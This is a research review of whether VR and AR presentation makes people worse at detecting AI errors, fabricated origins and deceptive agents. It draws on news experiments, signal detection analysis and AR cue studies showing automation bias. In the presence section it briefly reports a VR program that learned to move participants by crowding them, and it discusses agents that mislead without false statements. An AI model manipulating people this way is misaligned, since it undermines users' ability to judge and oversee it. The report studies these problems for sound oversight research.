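# Whether immersive presentation makes people worse at catching AI errors and deception

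## What immersion is, and what it means to catch an error

Immersive presentation means showing people computer-generated material through equipment that surrounds their senses or responds to their movements. A virtual reality (VR) headset replaces the wearer's view of the room. Augmented reality (AR) glasses leave the room visible and add objects or cues to it. AI systems now supply some of this material, including voices, human-looking guides, labels over real objects, and places that a user can explore. These systems make mistakes, and some people use them to deceive. Several researchers expect users to check such output less carefully than they would check text. The existing studies make this hard to settle, partly because many of them measure how much people believe or like what they see without measuring whether they notice what is wrong with it.

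Suppose an AI-generated description of a town hall demolished a century ago includes a gallery where the public could watch council debates, but the hall had no gallery. Someone reading the description can stop, reread the sentence and search for a floor plan. Someone who visits a reconstruction with the same error in a headset climbs a staircase, stands in the gallery and looks down into the chamber, without anyone having stated that the gallery existed.

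Brown, Bailenson and Hancock (2023), in *Misinformation in Virtual Reality*, coin the word "mis-experience" for false information that a person meets as an experience. They give an example from a class at Stanford University, where students built a virtual moonscape. The teaching staff walked up to the lunar lander, heard a sound behind them, turned round and saw a warehouse with film cameras and a catering table. Brown and colleagues expected mis-experiences to persuade powerfully, but knew of no research that had deliberately tested misinformation in VR.

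The equipment is on sale. In October 2026, XREAL opened orders for AR glasses that it developed with Google and Qualcomm, which have a 70-degree field of view and include Google's AI assistant, Gemini (Izadi, 2026, *XREAL AURA*). Prices start at $1,099 (Sood, 2026, *XREAL Aura brings Android XR and Gemini to your eyes*). Pre-orders for a second kind of glasses, which wearers address by saying "Hey Gemini", began on November 12 (Schenck, 2026, *Google is officially entering its 'Hey Gemini' era*). Current AI models still state falsehoods. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the AI unscripted in its test of AI-assisted work because a script would remove the errors that people have to handle.

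### Immersion, presence and embodiment

Immersion is a property of the equipment. It describes how far a display surrounds the senses and how it responds to movement. *A Separate Reality* (Slater and colleagues, 2022), a review of VR research, treats one system as more immersive than another if it can simulate the experience of using the other, but not the reverse. A headset can show its wearer a virtual desk with a virtual monitor on it, but a desktop monitor cannot reproduce the experience of wearing a headset.

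Presence is the user's sense of being in the place shown. Slater and colleagues divide it into "place illusion", the sense of being there, and "plausibility", the sense that the events are really happening. People experience both illusions even when they know that they aren't in that place and that the events aren't real. For example, most people jump back if a virtual cube drops towards their toes.

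Embodiment, as this report uses the word, means giving an AI agent a visible or physical body, on a screen, in a headset or as a robot. (VR researchers often use it for the user's own virtual body, which is a different subject.)

Immersion, presence and embodiment do not always occur together, and most of the examples here come from Slater and colleagues. A person in a headset can read a virtual book. Immersion is high and the reader feels present in the virtual room, but the book's claims are still text. On a video call, the caller accepts the conversation as real but does not feel that they have left home. Better equipment does not guarantee more presence either. One experiment staged a fire in a virtual bar with the best rendering the team had ever used, but its presence scores were among the lowest they had seen because one character kept repeating the same movements. Embodiment does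 not require a display, as with a robot in an office, and an AR arrow pointing down a corridor is displayed without having a body.

A study that compares a web page with a talking guide in a headset changes the equipment, the feeling of being there, the agent's body and the ease of rereading all at once. If people miss more errors with the headset, the study can't show which of these changes caused it.

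### Why people might check less

The best-known argument comes from credibility research. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, proposed that features of a medium act as cues that can trigger heuristics, or rules of thumb for judging content without examining it. One is the realism heuristic, which says that content is more likely to be true if it looks more like the real world. Pictures and sound need little decoding, so people trust them more readily than text, which they know is a writer's account of events. For VR, Sundar added a "being-there" heuristic, by which people treat the authenticity and intensity of their own experience as evidence for the content.

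This argument has a gap when applied to facts. Place illusion and plausibility concern what seems to be happening around the user now, but whether the demolished hall had a gallery is a question about the past. A visitor can feel entirely present in the gallery and still wonder who drew the plans. To infer that the scene is accurate because it feels real, the visitor must also apply the realism heuristic or something like it, and presence scores alone cannot show that anyone did so.

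Immersion can also make people miss errors by taking up their attention, even if it doesn't change what they trust. A user busy exploring the chamber has less attention for the guide's dates. Sundar expected rich combinations of sight and sound to leave some users too drained to evaluate the content well. He also thought that users who noticed the distraction might become more alert to questions of credibility.

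People may respond to an AI with a body out of social habit. They already apply social rules to computers, and Sundar expected this tendency to be stronger when the computer has human characteristics such as a voice or a personality. Interrupting someone who is looking at you to dispute a date is more awkward than interrupting a text, and some of that awkwardness may carry over to a virtual guide. A body can also influence people without speech. Slater and colleagues describe a learning program that controlled a human character in VR. The program learned by trial and error that participants backed away when the character came too close, and it used this to move them to a chosen spot.

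The plainest reason is that checking is harder in a headset. Someone at a desktop screen can turn their head and see the real room, with its phone and reference books. In a headset, as Slater and colleagues stress, turning the head only shows more of the virtual world. To check the gallery, the visitor has to take off the headset or open a tool inside it, and they can't hear a spoken sentence again unless the system offers a replay. This difficulty depends more on design than on psychology. It is smaller with AR glasses that leave the room in view, and a pause button and a transcript would reduce it for headsets too.

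### Why people might check more

A scene also contains more details that can be wrong. Slater and colleagues rebuilt a 1983 Dire Straits concert in VR, and some participants noticed that the drummer moved out of time with the beat. One noticed that nobody in the audience was smoking. Someone writing an account of the concert would have had no reason to mention either detail. A system that renders the hall's gallery has to specify a staircase, a ceiling height and a line of sight to the speaker's chair, and an architect might notice that the staircase would have run through a window.

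Whether a detail counts as an error depends largely on what the participant knows. The missing cigarettes counted as an error only for participants who knew that people could still smoke in London theatres at the time.

People can catch some AI errors without expertise. *When Generative AI Meets Extended Reality* (2026) gives two examples of AI hallucination (the production of false or baseless content) in VR and AR: a virtual cup that floats in the air, and an incorrect annotation on a real object. Anyone can see that the cup is wrong, but the annotation looks just like a correct one, so spotting obvious errors may be poor practice for catching subtle ones.

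Even visible errors do not always strike people as wrong. In another environment that Slater and colleagues describe, a whale swam between tall buildings and people accepted it without comment. In a virtual chess game, the pieces flew to their squares at a touch, and a participant explained, "In this world that is the way things are." People who treat a virtual place as having its own rules can excuse an impossibility that they would have questioned in a documentary.

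Sundar's theory also gives reasons to expect more doubt. Under the "bells-and-whistles heuristic", people take an elaborate display as a sign that there is little behind it. He cites several studies in which college-age participants rated text, or text with pictures, more positively than audio and video, which he attributes to people associating text with newspapers and their editors. Under the "machine heuristic", people assume that a machine's choices are free of bias. A human-looking interface weakens this assumption, so a guide with a face could seem less objective than the same program without one. The studies behind these ideas measured how people rated content, not whether they caught errors in it.

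One result contradicts the idea that presence makes people easier to sway. Pan and colleagues had doctors and medical trainees see virtual patients who insisted on antibiotics even when the signs pointed to a virus. Almost all the trainees prescribed them. Among the doctors, according to Slater and colleagues, those who reported more presence were *less* likely to give in, plausibly because a convincing consultation brought out their habits from real ones. The outcome was resistance to pressure, and the finding is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat presence as a measure of gullibility.

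### Three things to catch, and four ways to measure

"Catching" the AI can mean noticing a false statement, a fabricated origin, or an agent that means to mislead.

A false statement is wrong about the world. Brown and colleagues adopt a definition of misinformation as whatever contradicts the best expert evidence available at the time. This definition covers the false gallery whether a sentence says it existed or a staircase leads to it. To catch the error, a person needs to know about the hall or have access to someone else's knowledge of it.

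An origin is fabricated when the material does not come from where it appears to come from. Suppose the system presents its town hall as a laser scan made before the demolition, but an AI model invented the scan. The model could still have got every room right, by luck or good research. The flaws in light and movement help here because they are evidence of how the scan was made, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it is accurate. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) measured this kind of detection by asking participants which of their online teammates were AI. Even participants who identified every teammate correctly would not have learned from this whether any of them was telling the truth.

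An agent may deliberately mislead people without saying anything false. The character that crowded people across a virtual room made no claims, so a participant would have had nothing to fact-check. To detect such an agent, people have to work out the purpose of its behaviour, usually from a series of acts that each look innocent. Brown and colleagues distinguish misinformation in general from disinformation, which someone spreads deliberately to cause harm. They argued in 2023 that false content in VR was likely to be deliberate, because a convincing scene could take thousands of hours to build. They also expected generative AI to change how people make such scenes. Once anyone can produce the town hall from a short prompt, the effort behind it is no longer strong evidence of intent.

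Studies also differ in what they measure. In the town hall example, a researcher could ask visitors afterwards whether the building had a gallery (belief), have them rate the guide's reliability (trust), see whether they vote for the restoration plan the guide recommends (following), or count how many of the false features they report (detection). None of these measures can substitute for another. A visitor may distrust the guide but still vote for the plan for lack of better information, and another may doubt that the gallery existed but not say so. Peh and colleagues make a similar distinction, in discussing tests of AI literacy, between knowing that models hallucinate and catching a hallucination in one's own work under time pressure.

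### Sensitivity and criterion

Even a direct count of reported errors is ambiguous. A visitor who reports few may be unable to see them, or may see them and hesitate to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements from uncertain evidence, distinguishes these two cases. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for people who oversee AI. The paper defines sensitivity as how well people can detect errors, and response bias as their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system and the person, including the use of a headset, may affect either one.

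The theory assumes that every item, right or wrong, gives the observer some impression of wrongness, and that the impression varies from item to item. Errors produce stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap. The observer sets a threshold and reports whatever exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from errors and the average from correct items, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the usual formulas:

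d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the detection rate, the share of errors that the person reports. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that the person reports as errors. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 20% becomes about −0.84. When "signal" means an error, a positive c means the person wants more evidence before reporting one.

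All the numbers in the following table are invented. The first row shows people checking a text, and the other two show different ways a headset might change their performance.

| Invented case | Errors flagged | Correct items flagged | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Headset, people object less | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Headset, people discriminate worse | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

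People miss 40% of the errors in both headset cases, so a reader could not distinguish the two if a study reported only the detection rate. Where false alarms fall to 8%, people can still tell errors from correct items almost exactly as well as with text, but they have become more reluctant to flag anything. Where false alarms stay at 20%, errors have become harder to tell from correct items.

(The 0.29 in the last row can mislead. These people flag correct items just as often as readers of the text do, so their threshold has not moved relative to correct items. The midpoint has moved, because the two averages are now closer together. A change in c is therefore weak evidence of reluctance when d′ has changed too.)

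The two problems need different remedies. If people merely object less, it may be enough to tell them that errors are common, reward them for reports or give them an easy way to raise a doubt. With d′ still at 1.66, moving the threshold back to the midpoint would restore the performance with text, which is about 80% of errors detected and about 20% false alarms. If d′ has dropped to 1.09, people given the same encouragement would have to flag 40% of the correct items to catch 80% of the errors. Among 1,000 features of the town hall, 50 of them wrong, that means 380 false alarms to catch 40 errors, compared with 190 with text. These visitors need more evidence, such as the floor plan or a transcript, or time to stop and compare.

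Research on AI advice suggests that this is a practical worry. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers whether those were right or wrong. In another study in the review, three interventions reduced overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, in at least some configurations, but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Both results look more like a shift in threshold than a change in discrimination, but they concern reliance, so neither study settles the matter for detection. It is also unclear which way a polished presentation would move the threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) presents two competing hypotheses about language models that oversee other models' work, one that an elaborate show of rigour makes errors harder for them to catch, and the other that it makes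 them reject more work, including sound work.

All of this requires test material that contains correct items as well as errors. If only hits were scored, someone who objected to everything would get a perfect score. The sample also has to be large enough to make rates of 0% or 100% unlikely, because z has no finite value at either. A common correction, used in the study of online teammates, is to add half a response to each count and one to the number of items.

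Error detection is harder to score in a virtual building than in a paragraph, which is already divided into sentences. Someone has to decide beforehand which features of the hall count as items and which of them are correct. People may also report things that match no item. At the virtual concert, about half of the 20 participants in a pilot study perceived behaviour that the designers had not programmed, such as audience members staring at them. These reports are false alarms, but there is no item to count them against. Researchers can get round this by asking about a fixed list of features one at a time, but the questions then direct visitors' attention to features, such as the gallery, that they would have to notice unprompted on an ordinary tour.

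## News stories read as text and experienced in a headset

The New York Times has published some of its magazine stories both as text with pictures and as 360-degree video, which lets viewers look in any direction. Researchers can use pairs like these to vary the medium while keeping the story the same.

*Being There in the Midst of the Story* (Sundar, Kang and Oprean, 2017) compared three ways of presenting two news stories to 129 participants. "The Displaced" follows three refugees, and "The Click Effect" follows marine biologists trying to understand dolphin sounds. Each participant got both stories in a single medium: text with pictures, 360-degree video on a computer screen, or the same video in a cardboard viewer that holds a phone in front of the eyes. The researchers call the cardboard viewer version VR, although the wearer can only look around.

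Both video groups rated the source as more credible than the text group did, felt more empathy for the people in the stories, and were more willing to share the stories. The headset may have added little to this. In Swayne (2017), *Virtual reality makes journalism immersive, realism makes it credible*, a university press release on the study, Sundar says that 360-degree video on a computer does as well as the headset "on many things", although the headset is better at transporting people to the scene. The results for recall were less favourable. Sundar reports "some evidence" that all the interaction affected memory, and the team warned that video that demands more attention can hurt recall of details.

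Both stories were true, so the higher credibility ratings were not errors. If anything, a participant who trusted the Times more after watching its refugee film had moved closer to the right judgment. The ratings also don't establish how participants would have judged a false story. Credibility could have risen because the medium makes people believe everything more readily, which would also make a fabricated story more convincing, or because it makes good reporting easier to recognise, which would not.

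### Why realism and "being there" pulled apart

Sundar, Kang and Oprean also tried to explain why the medium mattered, using a mediation analysis. This analysis estimates how much the medium changes a feeling, such as the sense that the story is realistic, and how strongly that feeling is associated with the outcome among people who used the same medium. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the medium's influence that occurs through the feeling. The team examined three feelings (being there, interaction and realism) and found that they mediated the medium's relationship with credibility, recall and willingness to share.

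The indirect effects on trust seem to have worked against each other. According to Swayne, a stronger sense of being there went with lower trustworthiness ratings for the Times, while realism went with higher ones. To use invented numbers, if a headset raises both feelings by one point, and each point of realism adds 0.5 to credibility while each point of being there subtracts 0.2, credibility rises by 0.3 overall.

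This fits the realism heuristic better than Sundar's "being-there" heuristic. Sundar's explanation was that people may start to doubt what they see if VR puts them in a scene that seems unrealistic, for instance because it resembles a game.

The researchers could control which medium participants used, but not how realistic they found it. Participants who already trusted the Times may have found its films more realistic because of that trust, which would produce the same correlation.

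### Feeling informed without knowing more

*Informing Immersed Citizens* (Greber, Aaldering and Lecheler, 2024) lists the New York Times experiment among several in which immersive journalism reduced factual recall. Other experiments found no effect. One plausible reason for lower recall is that 360-degree news usually puts its facts in a voice-over, which competes with the view for the viewer's attention.

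Their own experiment, in Vienna, had 149 participants. Everyone wore a headset and saw the same report about a Syrian family in a Greek refugee camp, but the amount of control varied. One group watched an ordinary video, another could look around in a 360-degree version, and a third also had a map of the camp that let them choose the order and pace of the scenes.

Participants then answered seven multiple-choice questions about facts from the voice-over. They got 5.27 right on average, with no significant difference between the groups. However, the groups differed in how much they thought they had learned. On a seven-point scale, the ordinary-video group averaged 4.18, the group that could look around 4.74, and the group with the map 4.94. The ordinary-video and map groups differed by about half a standard deviation. Greber and colleagues interpret this as an "illusion of knowledge", meaning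 that people feel they know more without knowing more facts.

But the participants may have been partly right. In another test they saw 12 pictures, six from the report and six from a different video shot in the same camp on the same day. The two groups with 360-degree video tended to be better at telling these apart, although the difference was significant in only some analyses. If they had learned more about what the camp looked like, a quiz on the voice-over would not have measured it. Greber and colleagues make a similar point.

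An inflated sense of knowledge could still reduce checking, because people who feel well informed have less reason to look things up. The experiment did not test this, since participants had no errors to find and no way to look anything up. One result even suggests more caution, as people who could look around but not choose their route worried more than the other groups that they had missed something.

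Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but the experiment was too small to show that they were the same. The estimated difference between the map group and the ordinary-video group was 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to +0.5. An increase of 0.5 points would be about half a standard deviation, which is large enough to matter. Everyone wore a headset and nobody read a text version, so the experiment did not compare headsets with text.

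### A threshold for presence

Shin and Lee (2024) looked more closely at presence and credibility in *Harnessing 360‐Degree Video to Prompt Users to Think Along*. They showed 60 people a film about damaged coral reefs in Palau and the effort to restore them. Half watched in a headset, and half watched on a flat screen where they could change the view with a mouse and keyboard. Presence averaged 3.79 out of 5 in the headset and 3.03 on the screen.

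People who felt more present generally found the message more credible (standardised coefficient 0.37), but the relationship was curved. Credibility rose with presence only above about 2.5 on the five-point scale. Shin and Lee report that credibility decreased when presence was low. Presence and a general tendency to trust together explained 14% of the variation in credibility ratings.

Shin and Lee suggest that immersive content could backfire if it fails to create at least moderate presence. Given the averages and spreads in the paper, almost nobody in the headset group should have scored below 2.5 for presence. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the 30 participants in the screen group would have, so the lower end of the curve would describe seven or eight people at a computer. Shin and Lee found no outliers among them, but that is still very few people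 for inferring a threshold for headsets.

The model also has no direct path from the headset to credibility. The headset raised presence, and greater presence was associated with greater credibility, but the model does not test whether headset users found the film more credible than screen users did.

One part of this study comes close to measuring scrutiny. Participants spent three minutes writing down their thoughts, and coders marked each relevant thought as consistent or inconsistent with the film's message. Questioning whether the campaign was effective, for example, counted as inconsistent. People who found the film more credible had a larger share of consistent thoughts. But doubts about the campaign are not necessarily correct, and the causation may run the other way, since people who think of an objection will probably rate the message as less credible.

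The evidence on credibility is also mixed. Shin and Lee discuss a 2020 experiment by Greussing in which adding a 360-degree feature to photographs in climate news made the message less credible. They suspect that looking around inside a still image felt unnatural. That may be right, but they offered this explanation after the result was known.

### Voting for a train after riding it

*Virtual Reality as a Tool for Political Decision-Making?* (2022) reports a Swiss experiment in which 179 people, almost all students in Zurich, voted on a fictitious ballot initiative to spend public money on a Hyperloop in Switzerland. A Hyperloop is an ultrafast transport system that would connect cities in minutes. The researchers chose the initiative from 24 candidates because an earlier sample of 456 people had split almost evenly on it.

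Participants all read the same short summary, modelled on the official Swiss voting booklet, and voted by dividing 100 points between yes and no. The researchers then randomly gave each person five arguments for the initiative or five against it, either as text or in VR, and asked for a second vote. The VR version was a ride from Zurich to Geneva, with no narrator. The study therefore measured influence as a difference in how people allocated their points.

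| Average points for "yes" | Text | VR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First vote, after the same summary | 51.4 | 52.4 |
| Second vote, all participants | 45.2 | 61.3 |
| Second vote, after arguments for | 53.2 | 64.8 |
| Second vote, after arguments against | 37.0 | 57.6 |

(The 53.2 comes from combining the other averages with the group sizes.)

At the second vote, the VR group gave "yes" 16 points more than the text group, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. The content mattered less in VR. In the text group, people who saw the arguments for the initiative gave "yes" 16 points more than those who saw the arguments against it. In VR this gap was 7 points and was not statistically significant. Even people who saw the case against the Hyperloop in VR ended up supporting it more than the VR group had at the start.

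The arguments against the transport system were much harder to notice in VR than in the text, so the headset may not have stopped people from thinking about the arguments. In VR, they appeared as details such as a campaign poster at the station entrance, a newspaper headline about taxes, an alert about a missing internet connection and a sickness bag in the seat pocket. The researchers left out accidents for ethical reasons and found no good way to depict the gap between cities and countryside. Readers were told that the system's safety was still unclear, while headset users experienced a safe ride to Geneva.

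Some of this imbalance comes from the medium. A writer can say that a technology is unproven, but a VR designer has to show a train that either works or doesn't. The designers of the Hyperloop ride had to decide on seats, doors and platforms for something that did not exist. After the VR version, one participant said "it just felt like I was on a fast train" and became less sceptical of the initiative. But the ride was smooth because the designers had programmed it that way, so it provided very little evidence about whether a real Hyperloop would work.

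The researchers also interviewed 32 participants. Text readers generally noticed that the story gave only one side, while very few VR users recognised a slant. This result is worrying and is the closest the study comes to measuring detection, but it comes from 16 interviews per format, and the slant was fainter in VR to begin with. The interviews also show that someone can trust a format less and still be influenced by it. One participant called the VR "a bit manipulative" and trusted the text more, but said the VR had influenced the whole process.

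Neither vote was an error, because the railway was imaginary and there was no correct number of points to give it. Novelty may also have contributed, since most interviewees who used VR had little or no previous experience with it.

### Interest, persuasion and a shortage of stories

In a study of 180 people published by Columbia Journalism Review, 360-degree video produced more empathy than text articles and a stronger desire to act or learn more about the topic. Wanting to learn more could lead someone to check the story or, equally, to watch another film by the same producer.

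For *Can Virtual Reality Change Minds?*, Gülcan and Atay (2026) held focus groups with 32 people in Northern Cyprus about a documentary on a Syrian refugee girl in Lebanon. Those who watched it in VR said their views of refugees had become more positive. Those who watched the flat version found it uncomfortable but generally did not report a change of view. Gülcan and Atay relied on these self-reports and did not test what participants had understood or questioned.

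None of this is direct evidence of reduced scrutiny. People can change their minds after examining a documentary carefully and concluding that it is accurate, while an uninterested viewer can miss every mistake. To measure scrutiny, researchers would need to know which claims each person questioned and whether those claims were false.

The studies also have small samples, so they can miss modest effects and tend to overestimate the ones that reach significance. With about 43 people per medium, as in the New York Times experiment, the margin of error on a simple comparison is around ±0.4 standard deviations. With 30 per group, as in the coral study, it is about ±0.5. The samples are small partly for practical reasons. Shin and Lee, for instance, tested their participants in the laboratory one at a time.

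The studies tested too few stories to show how well their results apply to other news. Sundar, Kang and Oprean used two stories, and the effects were generally stronger for the one about dolphins than for the one about refugees. Greber and colleagues, Shin and Lee, and the Swiss researchers each used a single topic, so their results may depend on something particular to a refugee camp, a coral reef or a fast train. Testing 1,000 people on the same refugee film would give a precise estimate for that film, but it would not show how people respond to a crime report or a disputed election, where they may be more suspicious from the outset.

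Three of the five documentaries named here are about refugees. People may be unusually reluctant to question a narrator while looking at a family in a camp. That would affect text too, but perhaps not equally. Wehden, Küpper and colleagues note in *News from every angle* that researchers have rarely investigated even the perceived credibility of VR news, so there is little other work to draw on.

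### Experiments with false content

The closest experiment since Brown and colleagues pointed out the lack of tests of misinformation in VR is reported in *After Deception* (Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou, 2024). The researchers showed 951 people in Germany either real material or a deepfake, which uses AI to imitate a person's appearance or voice. The material was audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. They then told the people who had received a deepfake that it was fake.

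After this, those participants found audio-visual media in general less credible. People who had received real material did not become more distrustful, but they too lost some confidence in their ability to tell real media from fake. The format made little difference to these effects. Greber and colleagues also cite the experiment as evidence that 360-degree video is no more credible than ordinary video.

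This study has by far the largest sample among these studies, and its results don't support the idea that a more immersive format leaves people more deceived. But it had no text group, and the reported effects concern trust and confidence after the researchers had revealed the deception, so they don't show how many people would have spotted the fake themselves. Credibility ratings can't show this either, because they miss false beliefs and changes in attitude, as *Beyond Credibility* points out about manipulated video.

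There still seems to be no direct test that presents the same false claims in a headset and as text. This kind of comparison has been made outside VR. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* describes two experiments with 1,222 participants in total, who received information from what appeared to be a chatbot, a voice assistant or an online encyclopedia. The content was the same in each. It was accurate for half the topics and contained factual errors or contradicted itself for the other half. The researchers varied which topics had the errors so that an unusually believable topic would not distort the comparison.

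The coral film could be adapted in the same way. It presents taro farms as blocking up to 90% of the sediment that would otherwise harm the reefs. Researchers could give some participants this figure and others a false one. Within each group, some would hear the narrator give the figure in a headset and others would read it in the script. Comparing belief in the two figures across the two media would show whether the headset had shifted people's criterion or reduced their sensitivity.

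But few viewers know anything about taro farms, so most would be guessing in either medium. The film would also need errors that an attentive person can catch without expertise. For example, the narrator could say early on that the farms stop most of the sediment and later that most of it still reaches the reef. The researchers could give half of the headset group a replay button to see how much this reduces any difference between them and the readers.

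## Augmented-reality cues that sometimes point to the wrong place

Experiments on augmented-reality cues give participants errors to catch, which most of the news studies don't. Participants search a scene for a target, such as a camouflaged tank or a particular toy block, while the display marks where it probably is. On some trials the display marks the wrong object. In some experiments the scene also contains a danger that matters more than the target but isn't marked. Researchers count how often people reject a wrong cue or report the unmarked danger, so most of these studies measure whether people detect the display's errors or follow them. Military agencies have funded much of the work, and the cues simulate the output of target-recognition software.

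### Finding the tank and missing the bomb

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had 16 people look for tanks, soldiers and land mines in pictures of hilly terrain, on a display that covered 270 degrees around them. For half of the targets, an arrow pointed toward the target and turned into a frame once the target came into view. Sometimes the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which participants were told to prioritize reporting over everything else.

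The arrows helped people find the ordinary targets but made them more likely to miss the nuclear device. Researchers call this attentional tunnelling: people focus on whatever the cue marks and notice less of the rest of the scene. It can happen even when the cue is accurate, as when an arrow points correctly to a tank and the person misses the nuclear device.

Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, found the same pattern with 16 military personnel who piloted an unmanned aircraft while searching for camouflaged targets. Cues that were right 75% of the time helped less than cues that were always right, but they also caused less tunnelling. This is probably because people who know that a quarter of the cues are wrong have to look around more, which gives them more chances to notice something unexpected. If so, making a cue more accurate also makes people more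 likely to miss things it doesn't cover.

A more recent experiment found a similar narrowing in people walking around a real room. In *Scene Awareness While Using Multiple Navigation Aids in AR Search* (Kumaran, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 24 people hunted for virtual gems in an indoor space of about 208 square metres, sometimes with a radar on the display or arrows placed in the room. After each hunt, they saw a list of four objects and said which had been in the scene. With the radar, they recognised fewer of the objects that had been there than they did with no aid, although they knew the memory test was coming. One participant explained that "once you have the radar you simply follow the radar". The arrows did not significantly affect recognition.

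This study measured recall and had little data. Each participant had only two objects to recognise in each of the conditions compared, giving 48 answers per condition. The comparison also left out objects that had not been in the scene. Participants generally seem to have answered "absent" unless they were sure, so the radar may have made them see less or only made them less willing to say that they had seen something.

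*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* is the main counterexample. In this 2022 experiment, 40 soldiers in a VR headset used an approaching figure's camouflage to judge whether he was a friend or an enemy, and reported any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Highlighting the figure had minimal effect on their judgments or on whether they noticed the civilian. When the highlight was a bright box around the figure, the soldiers let him come slightly closer before deciding, to 25 metres instead of 27.7 metres without highlighting.

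The highlighting in that experiment was poor, however. Each civilian also had a one-in-three chance of being highlighted, so the soldiers usually saw three or four false highlights alongside the correct one. They knew to ignore these, and could easily do so because civilians wore no camouflage. The box also did not show whether the figure was a friend. The soldiers had little reason to rely on such a cue, so the result fits the earlier finding that unreliable cues cause less tunnelling, but it is less reassuring about cues that are nearly always right.

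### Following a wrong arrow

In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) looked at what people do when the cue is wrong. Their 56 participants, from an introductory psychology course, sat in a room with 48 objects made of coloured toy blocks. In each trial, they studied a picture of one object for five seconds, then had to find it while wearing a HoloLens 2, a see-through AR headset.

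Participants searched with each of three cues and with no cue. A green arrow pointed towards the object. A minimap, fixed in place on the display, marked the object on a plan of the room. An icon kept a picture of the object in view but did not show its location. The cues were always right for half of the participants. For the other half, they were wrong on 17% of trials, and the instructions warned these participants about this in capital letters.

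On a wrong trial, the target was missing from the room and a lookalike stood in its place. The arrow and the minimap led people to the lookalike, and the correct response was to select a plain blue block that meant "not present". With the arrow, accuracy fell from 89% when the cue was right to 13% when it was wrong. The minimap did almost exactly as badly. With the icon, accuracy fell from 80% to 43%. (The paper also gives 57% as the share of correct responses with the icon, but this appears to be the error rate.)

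Each person saw only two wrong arrows, so the 13% represents about seven correct responses out of 56. The difference between the arrow and the icon is still too large to attribute to chance.

Some people correctly rejected the wrong arrows, taking 41 seconds on average. Most responses were wrong, however, and these took an average of 11 seconds. Researchers call such quick acceptance automation bias. It is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without adequately examining the evidence behind it, and it results in overreliance when the recommendation is wrong.

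The icon probably had an advantage because its picture was accurate and stayed in view, so people could compare it directly with the lookalike, whereas arrow users had to rely on their memory. The icon was "wrong" only in that the object it showed wasn't in the room. Searches took about 15 seconds longer with the icon than with the arrow, and also longer than with no cue.

Counting every mistake made with a correct cue as a false alarm gives a rough estimate of sensitivity (d′) from these figures. On that assumption, arrow users rejected 13% of wrong cues and at most 11% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. For icon users, d′ is about 0.7. The estimate is crude because people who rejected the lookalike but then chose another wrong object were also counted as making an error. Still, it suggests that arrow users mostly had trouble telling right cues from wrong ones, and another warning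 to be suspicious would not have helped much with that.

Overall accuracy obscures these effects. With 10 correct arrows and two wrong ones, it works out to about 76%, compared with about 74% for the icon and 65% for people searching without a cue. Someone choosing between the arrow and the icon on overall accuracy and speed would pick the arrow, without learning that its users missed nearly every error.

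The arrow's contribution to the failure is harder to estimate, because some people would have chosen the lookalike without it. Warden and colleagues estimate this from the overall error rate in uncued searches, but the target was present in most of those. A fairer comparison would use uncued searches in which only the lookalike was present, and people may well do worse than 65% on those.

### Errors from a real vision model

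*Beyond the Wizard of Oz* (Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues, 2024) used a search task similar to Warden and colleagues', but its errors came from a machine-learning model instead of a script. A camera on the headset fed images to a small object-recognition model, and an arrow pointed to whatever the model identified as the target. The researchers had trained the model entirely on synthetic images, so it had never processed a photograph of the real blocks. The model could also correct a wrong cue during a search, when the wearer turned and the camera captured the right object.

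Of the 53 participants, 28 had perfect cues and 25 had the model's cues, which were right 88.9% of the time. Perfect cues raised accuracy from 88% to 99% and cut the average search from 9.2 seconds to 3.7. The model's cues saved only about a second, and accuracy stayed at about 90%, not significantly different from searching without cues.

*Cooking Up a Better AR Experience* (Raikwar, 2024), the dissertation that includes this experiment, reports that accuracy was 88% with a correct cue and 33% with a wrong one. The average time rose from 7.3 seconds with a correct cue to 16.3 seconds with a wrong one.

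| Cue | Accuracy without a cue | Cue right | Cue wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrow, scripted errors (Warden and colleagues) | 65% | 89% | 13% |
| Icon, scripted errors (Warden and colleagues) | 65% | 80% | 43% |
| Arrow, the model's own errors (Raikwar) | 90% | 88% | 33% |

The numbers in the last row are not quite consistent. If cues were right 88.9% of the time, accuracies of 88% with correct cues and 33% with wrong ones should average about 82%, but the overall figure was 90.7%. A separate count also shows that people usually followed the wrong cues (88 of 112).

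People got 33% of the wrong-cue trials right with the model and only 13% with the scripted arrow. If anything, this suggests that the scripted system produced the stronger automation bias, although Raikwar concludes that a real system does. But the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, because in the later experiment the real target was still in the room and people could find it after rejecting the cue.

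Using a real model also makes the effect of its errors harder to isolate, because the model may have confused the same objects that people find confusing anyway. Participants searching alone made errors on about 10% of trials, close to the model's 11%, so the same few objects could account for many of the errors in both cases. Comparing accuracy on the same objects with and without the wrong cue would settle this.

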